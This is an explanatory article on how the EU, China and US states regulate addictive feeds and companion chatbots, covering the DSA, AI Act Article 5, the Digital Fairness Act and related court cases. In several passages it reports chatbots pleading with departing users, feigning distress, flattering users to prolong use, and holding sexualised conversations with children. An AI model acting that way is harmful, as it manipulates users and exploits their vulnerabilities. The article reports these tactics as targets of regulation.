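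Of the measures here, this one is the most relevant to restraint. It would keep TikTok from treating what people can't stop watching as a sign of what they want. It might also make the feed worse for the many people who never use such controls, because TikTok would know much less about what interests them. TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that its users have direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

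All these findings are preliminary. TikTok can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides, and the maximum fine is 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The AI Act's high bar

The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation outright. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits an AI system if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
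- These aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People consequently take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires a material distortion of behaviour and the same significant harm, but not a hidden or deceptive technique.

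The farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues tested show how high this bar is. Pleading with a user who has said goodbye may well be a manipulative technique, but in the experiments it delayed people only briefly, which isn't significant harm. A regulator would have to show that the harm built up over months, or that a particular user was in danger. Being tired or weak-willed late at night is also not one of the listed vulnerabilities. The case against a chatbot that persuades a gambler to go back to the casino would be much stronger.

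### An off switch for addictive features

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices and regulate addictive features directly in its Chapter III. Under the current rules, an authority generally has to show that a practice was likely to distort the average consumer's decision. An authority would not have to show this to establish a breach of Chapter III, according to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*.

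The proposal also includes two smaller changes. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", so laws originally written for shoppers would cover someone who stays in a feed for another hour. Under the proposal, vulnerability could also come from personal circumstances, not only from categories such as age, so a person going through a breakup might qualify where the AI Act would leave them out.

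For adults, the main remedy is an option to switch addictive features off. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, as calling it a "historic mistake" to offer only an opt-out. The Social Democrats want such features to stay off until a user explicitly asks for them.

The critics have a point, because a switch deep in a settings menu may help far fewer people than the limit-setting tool that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave their volunteers. But an adult who likes autoplay has a fair complaint if the law turns it off to protect others, though turning it back on takes only a moment.

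Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that two recent proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, are the first EU texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the Digital Fairness Act and could change it considerably.

### Rules for companion chatbots

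The proposed EU rules would also apply to chatbots that encourage people to keep coming back, according to the Centrum.cz news report *Evropský návrh chce omezit praktiky nutící uživatele trávit na internetu více času*, published in Czech. Lawmakers elsewhere have already written rules specifically for such chatbots.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025, which was still open to revision, barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contacts, control users psychologically or make them dependent. It also required providers to interrupt anyone who had chatted for two hours without a break. Under a rule about goals, investigators can look for a banned goal in a company's training documents without waiting for users to come to harm, but few companies are likely to write down "dependence"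 as a goal.

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 2026 and is mostly about safety and disclosure. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version would also have required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

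A second California bill, AB 1064, addressed flattery more directly. It would have barred children's access to companion chatbots that could foreseeably prioritize validating a child's beliefs over accuracy or safety, or engagement over their own safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, targets specific techniques used on minors, including excessive praise meant to prolong use and feigned distress when a user tries to leave. This kind of rule is the easiest to check, since an auditor can test for feigned distress by saying goodbye to a chatbot 200 times, but it's also the easiest to get around with a new technique.

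In New Mexico, Biedscheid ordered Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with children. He was evidently more willing to restrict what a chatbot writes than how a feed ranks content. Reuters had earlier reported on company documents showing that the chatbots could have such conversations, according to Hay and colleagues.

### Is ranking a form of speech?

In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* (2024), the law professor Eric Goldman objected to the rulings that allowed the addiction lawsuits to proceed despite Section 230, and argued that school districts were blaming social media for many overlapping social problems. The scientific dispute over addiction gives his objection some force. That dispute matters less where the law doesn't require a diagnosis, as in Kaley's case, where the question was whether careless design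 had contributed to her harm.

Free speech is the more serious obstacle in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online. Ranking purely by engagement might therefore have less protection than ranking that reflects a company's views about what is worth reading. Real feeds mix the two, and a company that added quality measures to its ranking could improve its feed and also strengthen its free speech claim.

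Lower courts have not settled what this means for design rules. A 2024 California law restricts feeds personalised to minors' behaviour unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of that law stand for the time being but blocked the provision on hiding like counts, which it treated as a restriction on content. Biedscheid did nearly the reverse in New Mexico, where he ordered Meta to hide like counts but did not order changes to the feed. He was issuing an order against one company, not reviewing a statute, but the two decisions are hard to fit into a single rule about which features are speech.

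The companies' two defences also conflict, because a platform that convinces a court that its ranking is its own speech may then face liability for what it recommends. In 2024 another federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, and that Section 230 did not protect them because it covers only what other people say.

A chatbot generates its own replies, so Section 230 may not protect its developer much. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on the question.
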